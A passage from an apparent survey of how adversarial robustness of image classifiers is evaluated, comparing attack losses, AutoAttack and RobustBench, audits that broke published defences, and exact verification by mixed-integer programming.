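| 1 | 1 | 0.576 | −0.064 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.99991 | −1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | −1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | −2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 110 | 110 | 1 | 0 |

At a multiplier of 110, the search stays at x = 0. At 20 and 50 it moves in the right direction, but only because z₀ is constant in this example, so the term that rounding removes was already 0.

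When the correct logit does depend on the input, rounding can reverse the search. Take two classes with z₀ = 20 + 60x and z₁ = 30x on the interval from −1 to 1. The predicted class is 0 for x above −2/3 and 1 below it. At x = 0 the wrong class has a probability of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, and the true slope of cross-entropy is that probability times 30 − 60. This is negative, so maximising the loss moves x towards the counterexamples. In 32-bit arithmetic, the term containing 60 rounds to zero but the term containing 30 does not, so the computed slope is positive. From any start above about −0.11, the search moves to x = 1 and finds no counterexample. The margin loss has slope −30 everywhere and succeeds from every start.

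Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the same failure in a published CIFAR-10 network. They ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.031, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness. In their main experiment, the network classified 81.30% of the test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 79.67% under an attack on cross-entropy and to 41.16% under an attack on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.

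### Losses that ignore the scale, and one that does not

The margin loss is the difference between two logits, so multiplying every logit by ten also multiplies the loss's gradient by ten. The gradient's signs stay the same, so signed gradient steps reach the same points. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could still mask the gradients in principle, because their values could become too large or too small for the number format.

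They proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) to remove the dependence altogether. Let z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ be the largest and third-largest logits. Then

DLR = (largest logit of any other class − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

This is the margin loss divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. A constant added to every logit cancels in both differences, and a positive number multiplying every logit cancels between numerator and denominator. The denominator is positive unless the top three logits tie, so DLR has the same sign as the margin loss, and a positive value still proves that the label is wrong. For a correctly classified input, DLR lies between −1 and 0. In the one-number example, it is −1 at the centre, −0.023 at x = −0.8 and 0.095 at x = −1, whatever the multiplier.

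Croce and Hein argue that the denominator of the DLR loss steers the search towards inputs where the top two logits are close and the third is well below, which favours a change of label. But the denominator also lets the loss rise when the label is no closer to changing. Logits of 5, 4 and 3 give a DLR of −0.5, and logits of 5, 4 and 1 give −0.25, but the correct class leads by 1 in both cases.

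A targeted version needs a different denominator. If the target were the class with the third-largest logit, the original formula would give (z₍₃₎ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), which is −1 for every correctly classified input, so its gradient would be zero. Croce and Hein therefore replace z₍₃₎ in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. The targeted loss needs at least four classes, while the untargeted loss needs at least three.

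Cross-entropy can also be made scale-invariant by dividing all logits by the gap between the top two before applying softmax. The gap becomes 1, so the largest probability is at most 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73, far below the values that round to 1.

The probability margin loss goes back to probabilities. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, define it as p_max − p_y, where p_max is the largest probability of any wrong class. It is positive exactly when the label is wrong. The slope of a probability is the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so the gradient is

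p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_max · ∇(log p_max)

The gradient of the probability margin, p_max − p_y, has two parts. The first lowers the correct class's probability and equals cross-entropy's gradient times p_y. The second raises the strongest rival's probability and has weight p_max. The margin loss is log p_max − log p_y, so its gradient has the same two parts, each with weight 1. With p_y = 0.9 and p_max = 0.05, the probability margin puts 18 times as much weight on lowering the correct class as on raising the rival. At a tie the two weights are equal, so its gradient points in the same direction as the margin loss's.

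Xie and colleagues present this shifting balance as the advantage of their loss. The price is that it saturates like cross-entropy: when p_y is close to 1, the first part vanishes for the reason already given and the second because p_max is close to 0. The four losses respond to changes in the logits as follows:

| Loss | Adding a constant to every logit | Multiplying every logit by a positive number | Positive exactly when the label is wrong |
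|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | no effect | changes the value and the direction of the gradient | no |
| Margin | no effect | changes the value only | yes |
| DLR | no effect | no effect | yes |
| Probability margin | no effect | changes the value and the direction of the gradient | yes |

### Early scores: the loss against the number of restarts

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed seven losses in 2017, some computed from probabilities and some from logits. According to Gowal and colleagues, the first was cross-entropy, the sixth was closely related to the margin loss, and Carlini and Wagner reported a slight advantage for the margin loss in some cases. Croce and Hein call the margin loss "CW" after Carlini and Wagner.

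In 2019, Gowal and colleagues tested whether one targeted loss per class does better than a single loss with more restarts. They attacked three networks with public leaderboards, where researchers competed to lower a fixed network's accuracy. Two came from MadryLab, which helped to establish adversarial training, and the third was a TRADES network. Ordinary PGD and MultiTargeted each got 1.8 million gradient computations per image on MNIST and 180,000 on CIFAR-10, always in runs of 1,000 steps. A third attack combined the two by adding a margin-loss run to each round of targeted runs, which took about 11% more computation. The table gives the percentage of test images that each attack left correctly classified.

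| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted | Combined | Worst case over all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MadryLab, MNIST | 0.3 | 88.21 | 88.43 | 88.36 | 88.18 |
| MadryLab, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 44.51 | 44.05 | 44.03 | 44.03 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 53.70 | 53.07 | 53.07 | 53.05 |

(The paper's abstract credits the 88.36% and 44.03% to MultiTargeted, but its table of results gives them to the combined attack.)

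Both test sets have 10,000 images, so a difference of 0.01 percentage points is one image. On MNIST, ordinary PGD succeeded on 22 more images than MultiTargeted. On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted succeeded on 46 more images than ordinary PGD on one network and 63 more on the other. Gowal and colleagues tuned ordinary PGD by grid search but kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed. This favoured ordinary PGD, so MultiTargeted's lead on CIFAR-10 is more convincing.

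Tuning alone could matter more than the choice between these attacks. The MNIST leaderboard listed an accuracy of 89.62% for 100 steps and 50 runs. The version tuned by Gowal and colleagues lowered this to 89.03% with the same steps and runs, which is 59 fewer correctly classified images. So an experiment that tunes one loss and runs another with default settings can easily produce a difference that the losses did not cause.

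On four CIFAR-10 networks, attacked at radius 8/255 with runs of 200 steps, ordinary PGD stopped improving as the number of runs grew, and MultiTargeted with a single run per class beat ordinary PGD with hundreds of runs. Gowal and colleagues take this as a sign that, for some images, very few starting points lead to a counterexample. In the one-number example, all the margin-loss runs that miss the counterexamples end with the same loss. Many runs ending with similar losses is therefore weak evidence that no higher loss exists.

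A weak attack can also change which network looks more robust. Gowal and colleagues attacked three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at radius 16/255, including a standard 152-layer network and the same design with extra "denoising" blocks. The denoising network looked more robust than the standard one under ordinary PGD, but the two were on par under MultiTargeted.

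### Forty-three networks and three losses

Gowal and colleagues tested a handful of networks. Croce and Hein compared cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on 43 that other researchers had trained for ℓ∞ robustness. They also varied the search. Their Auto-PGD removes the need to choose a step size:

1. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and adds momentum, so that each move keeps part of the previous one.
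2. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step was not halved there.
3. After each halving, it continues from the best input found so far.

Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. Ordinary PGD ran with three step sizes, with and without momentum. The version that most often performed best used momentum and steps of ε/4. The table gives the percentage of images that stayed unbroken, averaged over the 43 networks.

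| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 |
| Margin | 50.42 | 49.46 |
| DLR | 50.47 | 48.53 |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowers the average by about 4.5 points with either search. Replacing PGD with Auto-PGD lowers it by 0.8 to 1.9 points. DLR beats the margin loss by less than a point with Auto-PGD and not at all with PGD. DLR's main benefit is that it fails badly less often. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and never more than 5 points stronger. For networks trained against ℓ2 changes, the losses differed only slightly.

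Croce and Hein list results for Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and Auto-PGD on targeted DLR for 25 CIFAR-10 networks at radius 8/255. The median gap between the two attacks is about 3 points, but it exceeds 10 points on seven networks and reaches 89 on one, where the cross-entropy attack left 89.48% of the images unbroken and the DLR attack left none. On a MadryLab network the gap is half a point. Cross-entropy is therefore slightly weaker than targeted DLR on most of these networks and much weaker on a minority.

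Part of that gap comes from targeting. Croce and Hein compared untargeted DLR, with five restarts, to targeted DLR aimed at the nine wrong classes with the highest initial scores. The targeted attack was stronger in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The untargeted attack was usually stronger on MNIST, as it had been for Gowal and colleagues. But the targeted attack used 80% more steps (nine runs of 100, versus five), so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of targeting.

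### From a comparison to a standard test

No single loss won everywhere, so Croce and Hein combined several searches in AutoAttack. It has four parts, and an image counts as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on targeted DLR, with 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
- The targeted version of FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), also with 100 steps for each of nine classes. It looks for the smallest change that alters the label, so it is a closest-input search.
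- Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries. It changes the image at random, keeps changes that help, and uses no gradients.

The package uses the same settings for every network, so a tester cannot tune the attack too little. Croce and Hein kept cross-entropy despite its poor record because it gave the best results on networks with random components, where an attack has to lower the network's confidence and not just cross the boundary once. Square Attack covers cases where the gradients of every loss are misleading. Croce and Hein ran the package on more than 50 published networks, and for nearly all of them it found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported.

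*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned the package into a public leaderboard with fixed radii of 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. The leaderboard accepts only networks on which such a test is likely to work. A network must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying.

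AutoAttack also raises a warning when Square Attack lowers the accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level its gradient-based attacks reached. A gradient-free search should not beat a gradient-based one, so when it does, the gradients are probably misleading. If another attack breaks more images than AutoAttack, the leaderboard reports the resulting accuracy in a separate column. For the three top CIFAR-10 entries shown in the 2021 version of the paper, adding MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.06 points.

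The leaderboard also gives researchers more networks on which to test new losses. They had usually tested new attacks on the same two networks, one from MadryLab and one trained with TRADES. On the MadryLab network, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points, or three images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that some attacks may already have overfitted to these two networks.

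AutoAttack was still in use in 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, with AutoAttack as its test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs the same four component attacks on 1,024 validation images, and attributes AutoAttack's popularity to fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and a variety of attacks.

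### The probability margin on leaderboard networks

Xie and colleagues used 29 top-ranked RobustBench networks to compare their loss with the others: ten for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 and eleven for ImageNet, at the leaderboard's ℓ∞ radii. Each attack took 100 steps. These are the percentages of images left unbroken by PGD on three of the networks:

| Network | Cross-entropy | DLR | Margin | Probability margin |
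|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.60 | 71.61 | 71.56 | 71.34 |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 48.19 | 43.93 | 43.90 | 43.66 |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 59.47 | 59.80 | 59.31 | 57.97 |

The probability margin was the strongest loss on all 29 networks. Its lead over the next best was usually a few tenths of a point on the CIFAR networks and averaged about 1.3 points on ImageNet. Among the older losses, DLR beat cross-entropy on all 18 CIFAR networks, but cross-entropy beat DLR on eight of the eleven ImageNet networks, so the ranking that Croce and Hein found in 2020 doesn't hold in every setting.

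The choice of networks probably helps the new loss. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that most of the CIFAR-10 networks in their collection trained for ℓ∞ robustness were underconfident, meaning their probabilities were lower than their accuracy warranted. Such networks are unlikely to saturate softmax. On a network with very large logits, the probability margin should fail along with cross-entropy, but the comparison includes no test of this.

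The full Probability Margin Attack (PMA) spends the first 25 of its 100 steps on only one term of the probability margin, p_max or −p_y, and the remaining 75 on the full margin, p_max − p_y. Successive restarts are designed to alternate between the two terms, but Xie and colleagues got their best results with a single run, which by their algorithm starts with −p_y. The gradient of −p_y is p_y times the gradient of cross-entropy, so the two have the same sign. With signed steps, PMA in its best setting therefore takes 25 steps on cross-entropy and then 75 on the probability margin.

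Changing the loss within a run seems to help more than choosing the best single loss. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, the probability margin alone left 71.34% of the images unbroken, an earlier attack that alternates between objectives left 70.87%, and PMA left 70.67%. The alternating attack beat the probability margin alone on 28 of the 29 networks. A plausible reason is that when one loss stops rising at an input, another may still be able to rise from there. The comparison doesn't prove this, because PMA also uses its own step-size schedule, which returns to large steps when the loss changes.

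AutoAttack left 70.70% accuracy on the same network, slightly more than PMA did. Xie and colleagues report that PMA surpassed AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 networks, but their table shows PMA ahead on two and tied on the third. AutoAttack was stronger on the other 26 networks, by a few tenths of a point at most. PMA was faster, taking 718 seconds on one ImageNet network where AutoAttack took 22,328. Following PMA with a targeted Auto-PGD attack beat AutoAttack on all 29 networks, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time.

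The results also depend on the optimiser. Gowal and colleagues found Adam the most consistent choice, but when Xie and colleagues tried it on six networks with eight attacks, signed steps were stronger every time. With cross-entropy on one CIFAR-10 network, Adam left 72.26% of the images unbroken and signed steps left 70.65%. The two findings don't directly conflict, because Xie and colleagues parametrised the perturbation differently, started with a smaller step, and describe no reduction of the step during the run. A ranking of losses is therefore safest to read as specific to the optimiser and schedule used.

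### A million unlabelled images

Because the method needed little compute, Xie and colleagues could attack far more images than usual. They took a public collection of about three million captioned web images, removed placeholders, icons and statistical outliers, and kept one million. These images have no ImageNet labels, so an attack counted as successful if it changed the network's prediction. Xie and colleagues call the resulting score relative robustness.

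They attacked the five top-ranked ImageNet networks with 100 steps of PMA. Relative robustness was above 59% on the ImageNet test images but below 19% on the web pictures, and the ranking of the five networks changed. On the web pictures, PGD on cross-entropy left 3.56 to 11.86 points more images unbroken than PMA did. The choice of loss mattered less on the ImageNet test images, where the probability margin's advantage over cross-entropy was mostly one to three points.

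The fall probably comes from the kind of image, although Xie and colleagues describe it as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. AutoAttack would have taken months on the million images, so their supplementary results compare it with the other attacks on a random sample of 10,000. PMA left only 16.5% to 18% of that sample unbroken. The number of images therefore can't explain the fall. A web picture need not show any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the network may then prefer one class only weakly, so that a small change overturns its prediction.

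AutoAttack left between 16.3% and 17.6% of the sample unbroken, and PMA came within about 0.8 points of it on every network. Cross-entropy was much further off, especially on a network that mixes the outputs of two classifiers, where it left 29.46% unbroken, compared with 17.4% for PMA and 16.64% for AutoAttack.

### Counterexamples that every loss misses

These experiments can rank losses given equal compute, but the best loss may still miss many counterexamples. Adding more attacks is one way to look for them. Xie and colleagues ran PMA and 16 other attacks on the ten CIFAR-10 networks and counted an image as broken if any of the 17 succeeded. On nine networks, the resulting accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points below the accuracy under AutoAttack. On the tenth, which mixes the outputs of two classifiers, it was 67.07% rather than 68.06%, so AutoAttack missed counterexamples for at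 least 0.99% of the images.

The last attacks in the sequence added almost nothing, which could mean that few counterexamples remained or that the attacks all miss the same ones. The attacks have much in common, since 16 of the 17 follow gradients of the same logits within the same ball, and most use signed steps. In the one-number example, small-step searches on cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and the probability margin all end at x = 1 from any start above 0.137. The label is correct there, so all four searches miss the many counterexamples in the ball.

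Only a proof can establish a limit on the number of missed counterexamples. Croce and Hein mention one network with such a limit, an MNIST classifier that its developers trained to be easy to verify. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, AutoAttack found no counterexample for 93.96% of the test images, and a verifier had proved that at least 93.32% were robust. AutoAttack therefore missed counterexamples for at most 64 of the 10,000 images.

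## Published defences attacked a second time

For most published networks, no verifier has proved a useful lower bound on robust accuracy. A high score then means only that a search failed, either because counterexamples are rare or because the search was weak. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* that the usual test couldn't distinguish these explanations, because researchers tested the new network with the same algorithm that had generated its training counterexamples. When Bastani and colleagues trained an MNIST network on counterexamples from L-BFGS, it looked more robust than the old one to L-BFGS, but not to their own search, which solves a linear program on the region around the image where the network is linear.

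Four later audits tested published defences (changes to a network, its training or its inputs meant to make it robust) with stronger searches. The first two, both from 2018, are *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* by Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on published networks, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed a separate attack for each defence.

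| Audit | What it attacked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 5 defences | 4 fell to about 10% accuracy or less; adversarial training held |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 defences from one conference, ICLR 2018 | 6 broken completely, 1 partly, 2 held |
| Croce and Hein | 49 deterministic and 9 randomised networks | accuracy below the reported figure on 57 of the 58 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 defences from three leading conferences | all 13 weaker than reported, most no better than an undefended network |

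The rows overlap, so the counts don't add up to a total, but the overlap is useful as a check. For example, two teams attacked PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean an image before classifying it. Uesato and colleagues estimated gradients from the network's outputs and brought the accuracy down to 10%, while Athalye and colleagues replaced the cleaning step with a simpler function and brought it down to 9%.

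### A loss that does not match the property

One of the defences that Uesato and colleagues broke had won a competition. It puts a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. Its designers searched for counterexamples to the classifier alone, then passed them through the denoiser. In a replication of this test, the defence kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2/255. But the test maximises the loss of the classifier alone, while the robustness property is about the denoiser and classifier together. The denoiser is differentiable, so Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the two as one network, and accuracy fell to 0%.

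Tramèr and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in a defence that can reject inputs. It has a classifier and one detector per class, and it rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives a low score. Rejection counts as safe, so a counterexample needs a wrong class t that the classifier predicts and whose detector accepts the image. The designers' attack first made the label wrong and then raised the highest detector score among the wrong classes. This can end at an image that the classifier labels "cat" but only the "truck" detector accepts, which the defence rejects. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran one search per wrong class, raising the logit of t until the classifier predicted t and then raising the score of the detector for t. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

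A second version of the defence drops the classifier and predicts the class with the highest detector score. Its designers attacked it by maximising the highest wrong score, which is the margin loss without subtracting the correct class's score. If the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class 2, an attack that raises them to 9 and 6 triples this loss without changing the predicted label. Subtracting the correct class's score and running the attack once per class reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%.

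Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. An attack that maximises an inconsistent loss can fail even with a perfect optimiser, so more steps and restarts don't fix the problem.

### Gradients that vanish or mislead

Gradient masking is the opposite situation, in which the loss may be right but the network's gradients keep the search from finding counterexamples that exist. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" when the defence's design makes this inevitable, and they found them in seven of the nine defences they examined.

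**Non-differentiable steps.** Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes to the pixel leave the string unchanged, so the encoding's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues compute the network's output with the real encoding, but compute the gradient as if the encoding were a ramp. This approximation may make the search take more steps, but it doesn't weaken the evidence, because the real network still has to misclassify the final image. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, accuracy was 50% under an attack by the defence's designers and 0% under the new attack. When a preprocessing step returns roughly its own input, as JPEG compression does, the identity function can replace it in the gradient computation.

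One defence trains the network to place each image near a fixed vector for its class, and predicts the class whose vector is nearest. Tramèr and colleagues saw that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, a gap large enough for cross-entropy's gradient to round to zero. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%, so the rounding wasn't the whole problem. They then minimised the squared distance to each wrong class's vector in turn, and accuracy dropped below 0.5%.

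**Randomness.** Some defences change the image or the network at random on every run, so the gradient from one run doesn't match the next. Attackers can address this by averaging the gradient over many random draws at each step. One ImageNet defence resizes and pads the image at random. Its designers attacked a fixed set of 21 resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and considered an attack on a larger set computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled new patterns during the search and reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

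One defence blends each input with random other images. Its designers attacked it by averaging the final images of several failed attacks, which left about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients within each step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The same network scored 42.5% without the defence.

A random classifier also makes local robustness less clearly defined, since one image can get different labels on different runs. Athalye and colleagues dealt with this by counting an attack on the resizing defence as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. If one error were enough, another of the defences could be broken without any search. Tramèr and colleagues found that this defence misclassified unchanged test images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image until it failed.

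**Jagged outputs.** The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values survive, and the output jumps. The gradient is correct at each point but useless a short distance away. A gradient-free search avoids the problem by measuring the loss over a longer distance. Uesato and colleagues use SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which works as follows:

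1. Choose +1 or −1 at random for every pixel, giving a vector v.
2. Compute the loss at x + δv and x − δv, where δ is a small fixed distance.
3. Divide the difference by 2δ and multiply by v. This is a rough estimate of the gradient.
4. Average the estimates from many random vectors, take a step, and project back into the ball.

They used it to reduce the accuracy of a JPEG-compression defence from 15% to 0%, without using the gradient of the compression step. Tramèr and colleagues attacked k-winners-take-all in a similar way, averaging over 20,000 random perturbations of the image at every step. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% on an ordinarily trained network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% on an adversarially trained one.

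That last figure is far below the 40% to 50% that adversarial training alone usually achieves on CIFAR-10. The same happened with thermometer encoding, whose accuracy when combined with adversarial training fell from a reported 80% to 30%. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the inputs that its search finds, so if the defence disables that search during training, the network learns to resist only weak inputs.

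### Too few steps

One defence trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes. Nothing in it should disturb gradients. Its designers ran PGD for only ten steps of ε/10, barely enough to get from the centre of the ball to its edge. Tramèr and colleagues started from the designers' code and improved the search one change at a time, on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.01:

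| Search | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| as reported | 48% |
| steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs | 7% |
| a search from the far side of the boundary added | 5% |
| that search repeated | 0% |

The added search starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves towards it along the decision boundary. It found counterexamples that PGD kept missing, even after more steps had stopped lowering the accuracy under PGD. Accuracy that has levelled off in this way can still be well above the true robust accuracy.

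### Implementation faults and the 8.5% case

Some attacks failed because of errors in their code. For a defence built from many two-class networks, the code took a logarithm, applied softmax, and took a logarithm again, which is numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the redundant operations and switched to the margin loss, which cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57% to below 20%. Nine targeted runs with five restarts each brought it below 5%.

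A more instructive fault concerns a detector called "Turning a Weakness into a Strength". It rejects an image if random noise changes the classifier's probabilities too much, or if gradient descent needs too many steps to change the label. The designers ran PGD against it with two losses at a radius of 0.1. The attack succeeded on 8.5% of the images with cross-entropy and on over 32% with the margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues thought this gap was too large, because the two losses usually differ by a few percentage points.

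They read the code and found that it added the raw gradient, multiplied by a step size, to the image. Standard PGD in an ℓ∞ ball uses only the gradient's sign. With raw gradients, the length of each step depends on how steep the loss is. The length of the cross-entropy gradient can be 10⁻⁵ or less when the classifier is confident, and up to about 1 when its top two classes are nearly tied. The length of the margin loss's gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten.

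The one-number example reproduces the effect when its logits are multiplied by ten, the attack starts at x = −0.1, and the step size is 0.25. The slope is then −12 for the margin loss and about −0.0016 for cross-entropy.

| Step rule | Margin loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 × gradient | counterexample at step 1 | x ≈ −0.16 after 100 steps |
| 0.25 × sign of gradient | counterexample at step 3 | counterexample at step 3 |

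The losses do equally well with signed steps, but with raw steps cross-entropy barely moves the input, although its gradient points the right way. So the 8.5% and 32% measure how each loss behaves under an unusual step rule, not how well it identifies counterexamples.

Tramèr and colleagues inferred the cause from the code and the size of the gradients, and do not report rerunning both losses with signed steps. "Bug" may also be the wrong word, since the designers said they left out the sign deliberately when Tramèr and colleagues contacted them. But the designers' paper never defined its version of PGD, so readers could not have known that the sign was left out.

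The omission also affected the defence, because the detector estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting steps of the same unnormalised search. When the model classifies an image confidently, the gradient is tiny, so the search takes many steps even if the boundary is close. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with signed steps.

Their own attack did not combine the detector's two tests into one loss. It first took 100 signed steps to get a confidently misclassified image, which passes the noise test but lies too far from the boundary to pass the other. It then searched by bisection along the straight line back to the original image for a point that passes both. This left 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and under 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images.

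### Checks for a failed search

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a search is failing. Each is a result that a competent search shouldn't produce.

- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack. The longer search has probably got stuck.
- An attack without gradients beats one with them. On an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network, AutoAttack's gradient-free component left 20.44% accuracy and the best of its gradient-based components left 32.34%.
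- An attack with no limit on the change doesn't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds counterexamples where gradient search finds none.
- A much larger ball doesn't give a much higher success rate.

For images, the third check gives a simple numerical limit. If pixels run from 0 to 1, every image lies within 0.5 of uniform grey. A deterministic network gives the grey image one label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 can't exceed 10%. The paper proposing the defence built from two-class networks plotted accuracy against the radius and cited the falling curve as evidence against gradient masking, but the curve was still at nearly 40% at ε = 0.5.

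These checks can reveal masked gradients but cannot rule them out. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat passing the checks as proof that gradients were sound. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, describe a form of masking that the checks may miss. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step counterexamples with label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class below 1. At their strongest setting, the target was 0.25, with the other 0.75 spread over the nine remaining classes. Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose from 0% without smoothing to about 75% with it. The effect shrank when they trained on ten-step counterexamples.

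Naseer and colleagues' experiment is more convincing than their explanation. They argue that smoothing flattens the loss near the training images, but the key inequality in their proof sketch, as written, fails for the correct class. They also say that two published defences with heavy smoothing generally pass the five checks, but Croce and Hein's results suggest that at least one of them, feature scattering, was much weaker than it looked. Its designers had reported 60.6% accuracy, and AutoAttack reduced this to 36.64%.

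### How often defences fail

Every audit result rests on counterexamples, which prove that the reported accuracy was too high for that network and ball. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the designers of all thirteen defences, and the designers of twelve confirmed them. It is much harder to estimate how often new defences fail, because the auditors chose the cases. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrate different ideas, keeping only one when two shared an idea, but they reported every defence they picked, whatever the result. Croce and Hein could test only networks that they could obtain or retrain, and several researchers never answered their request. Athalye and colleagues come closest to a base rate, because they covered all the ICLR 2018 defences that claimed robustness to an attacker with full access and offered no proof. Seven of nine is a high rate, but it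 covers only one conference in one year.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be incorrect. When Croce and Hein tested published defences with AutoAttack, the median drop from the reported accuracy was about 4 percentage points among the 46 deterministic networks in their main results. Over all 49, the drop exceeded 10 points on 13 networks and 30 points on 8. The randomised networks did worse, with drops of more than 10 points on seven of nine. Adversarial training has held up in each audit that tested it alone. Uesato and colleagues found only 0.2% of the images on which SPSA succeeded and PGD failed, and AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of MadryLab's CIFAR-10 network from 47.04% to 44.04%.

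Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences whose designers tried an attack made for that defence rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They were still able to break the thirteen defences they studied, often because the designers had reused an attack made for an earlier defence. They conclude that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained k-winners-take-all defence to 18.5%, while their own attack reduced it to 0.16%. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

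RobustBench provides a wider sample, with more than 120 networks listed at the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). When Xie and colleagues attacked 29 of its top networks in 2024, their strongest combination barely improved on AutoAttack, though cross-entropy alone still missed many counterexamples. But the leaderboard's entry rules generally exclude defences with random outputs, zero gradients or internal optimisation loops. These features caused many of the failures in 2018 and 2020, so the small gaps on the leaderboard are weak evidence about new defences that use them.

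## Searches checked against known answers

Repeated attacks on a published defence can show that its reported accuracy was too high, but not how many counterexamples the strongest attack still missed. To count the misses, a tester must know which inputs have counterexamples without relying on the search under test. Researchers have done this by running exact solvers on networks the solvers can handle, and by training networks to contain a counterexample at a chosen place.

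### How an exact solver works

A mixed-integer program asks for the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, where some variables may only be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turn a ReLU network into such a program by giving each neuron a variable a that is either 0 or 1. Let x be the neuron's input, y its output, and l and u two numbers such that x stays between l and u throughout the ball. Then y = max(x, 0) holds exactly when

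y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the constraints y ≥ x and y ≤ x force y to equal x, so the neuron is active. If a = 0, the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 force y to be 0. The rest of the network consists of weighted sums, which are linear, and an ℓ∞ ball can be written as linear constraints. A solver can therefore search the whole ball for an input at which a wrong class has a higher score than the correct one.

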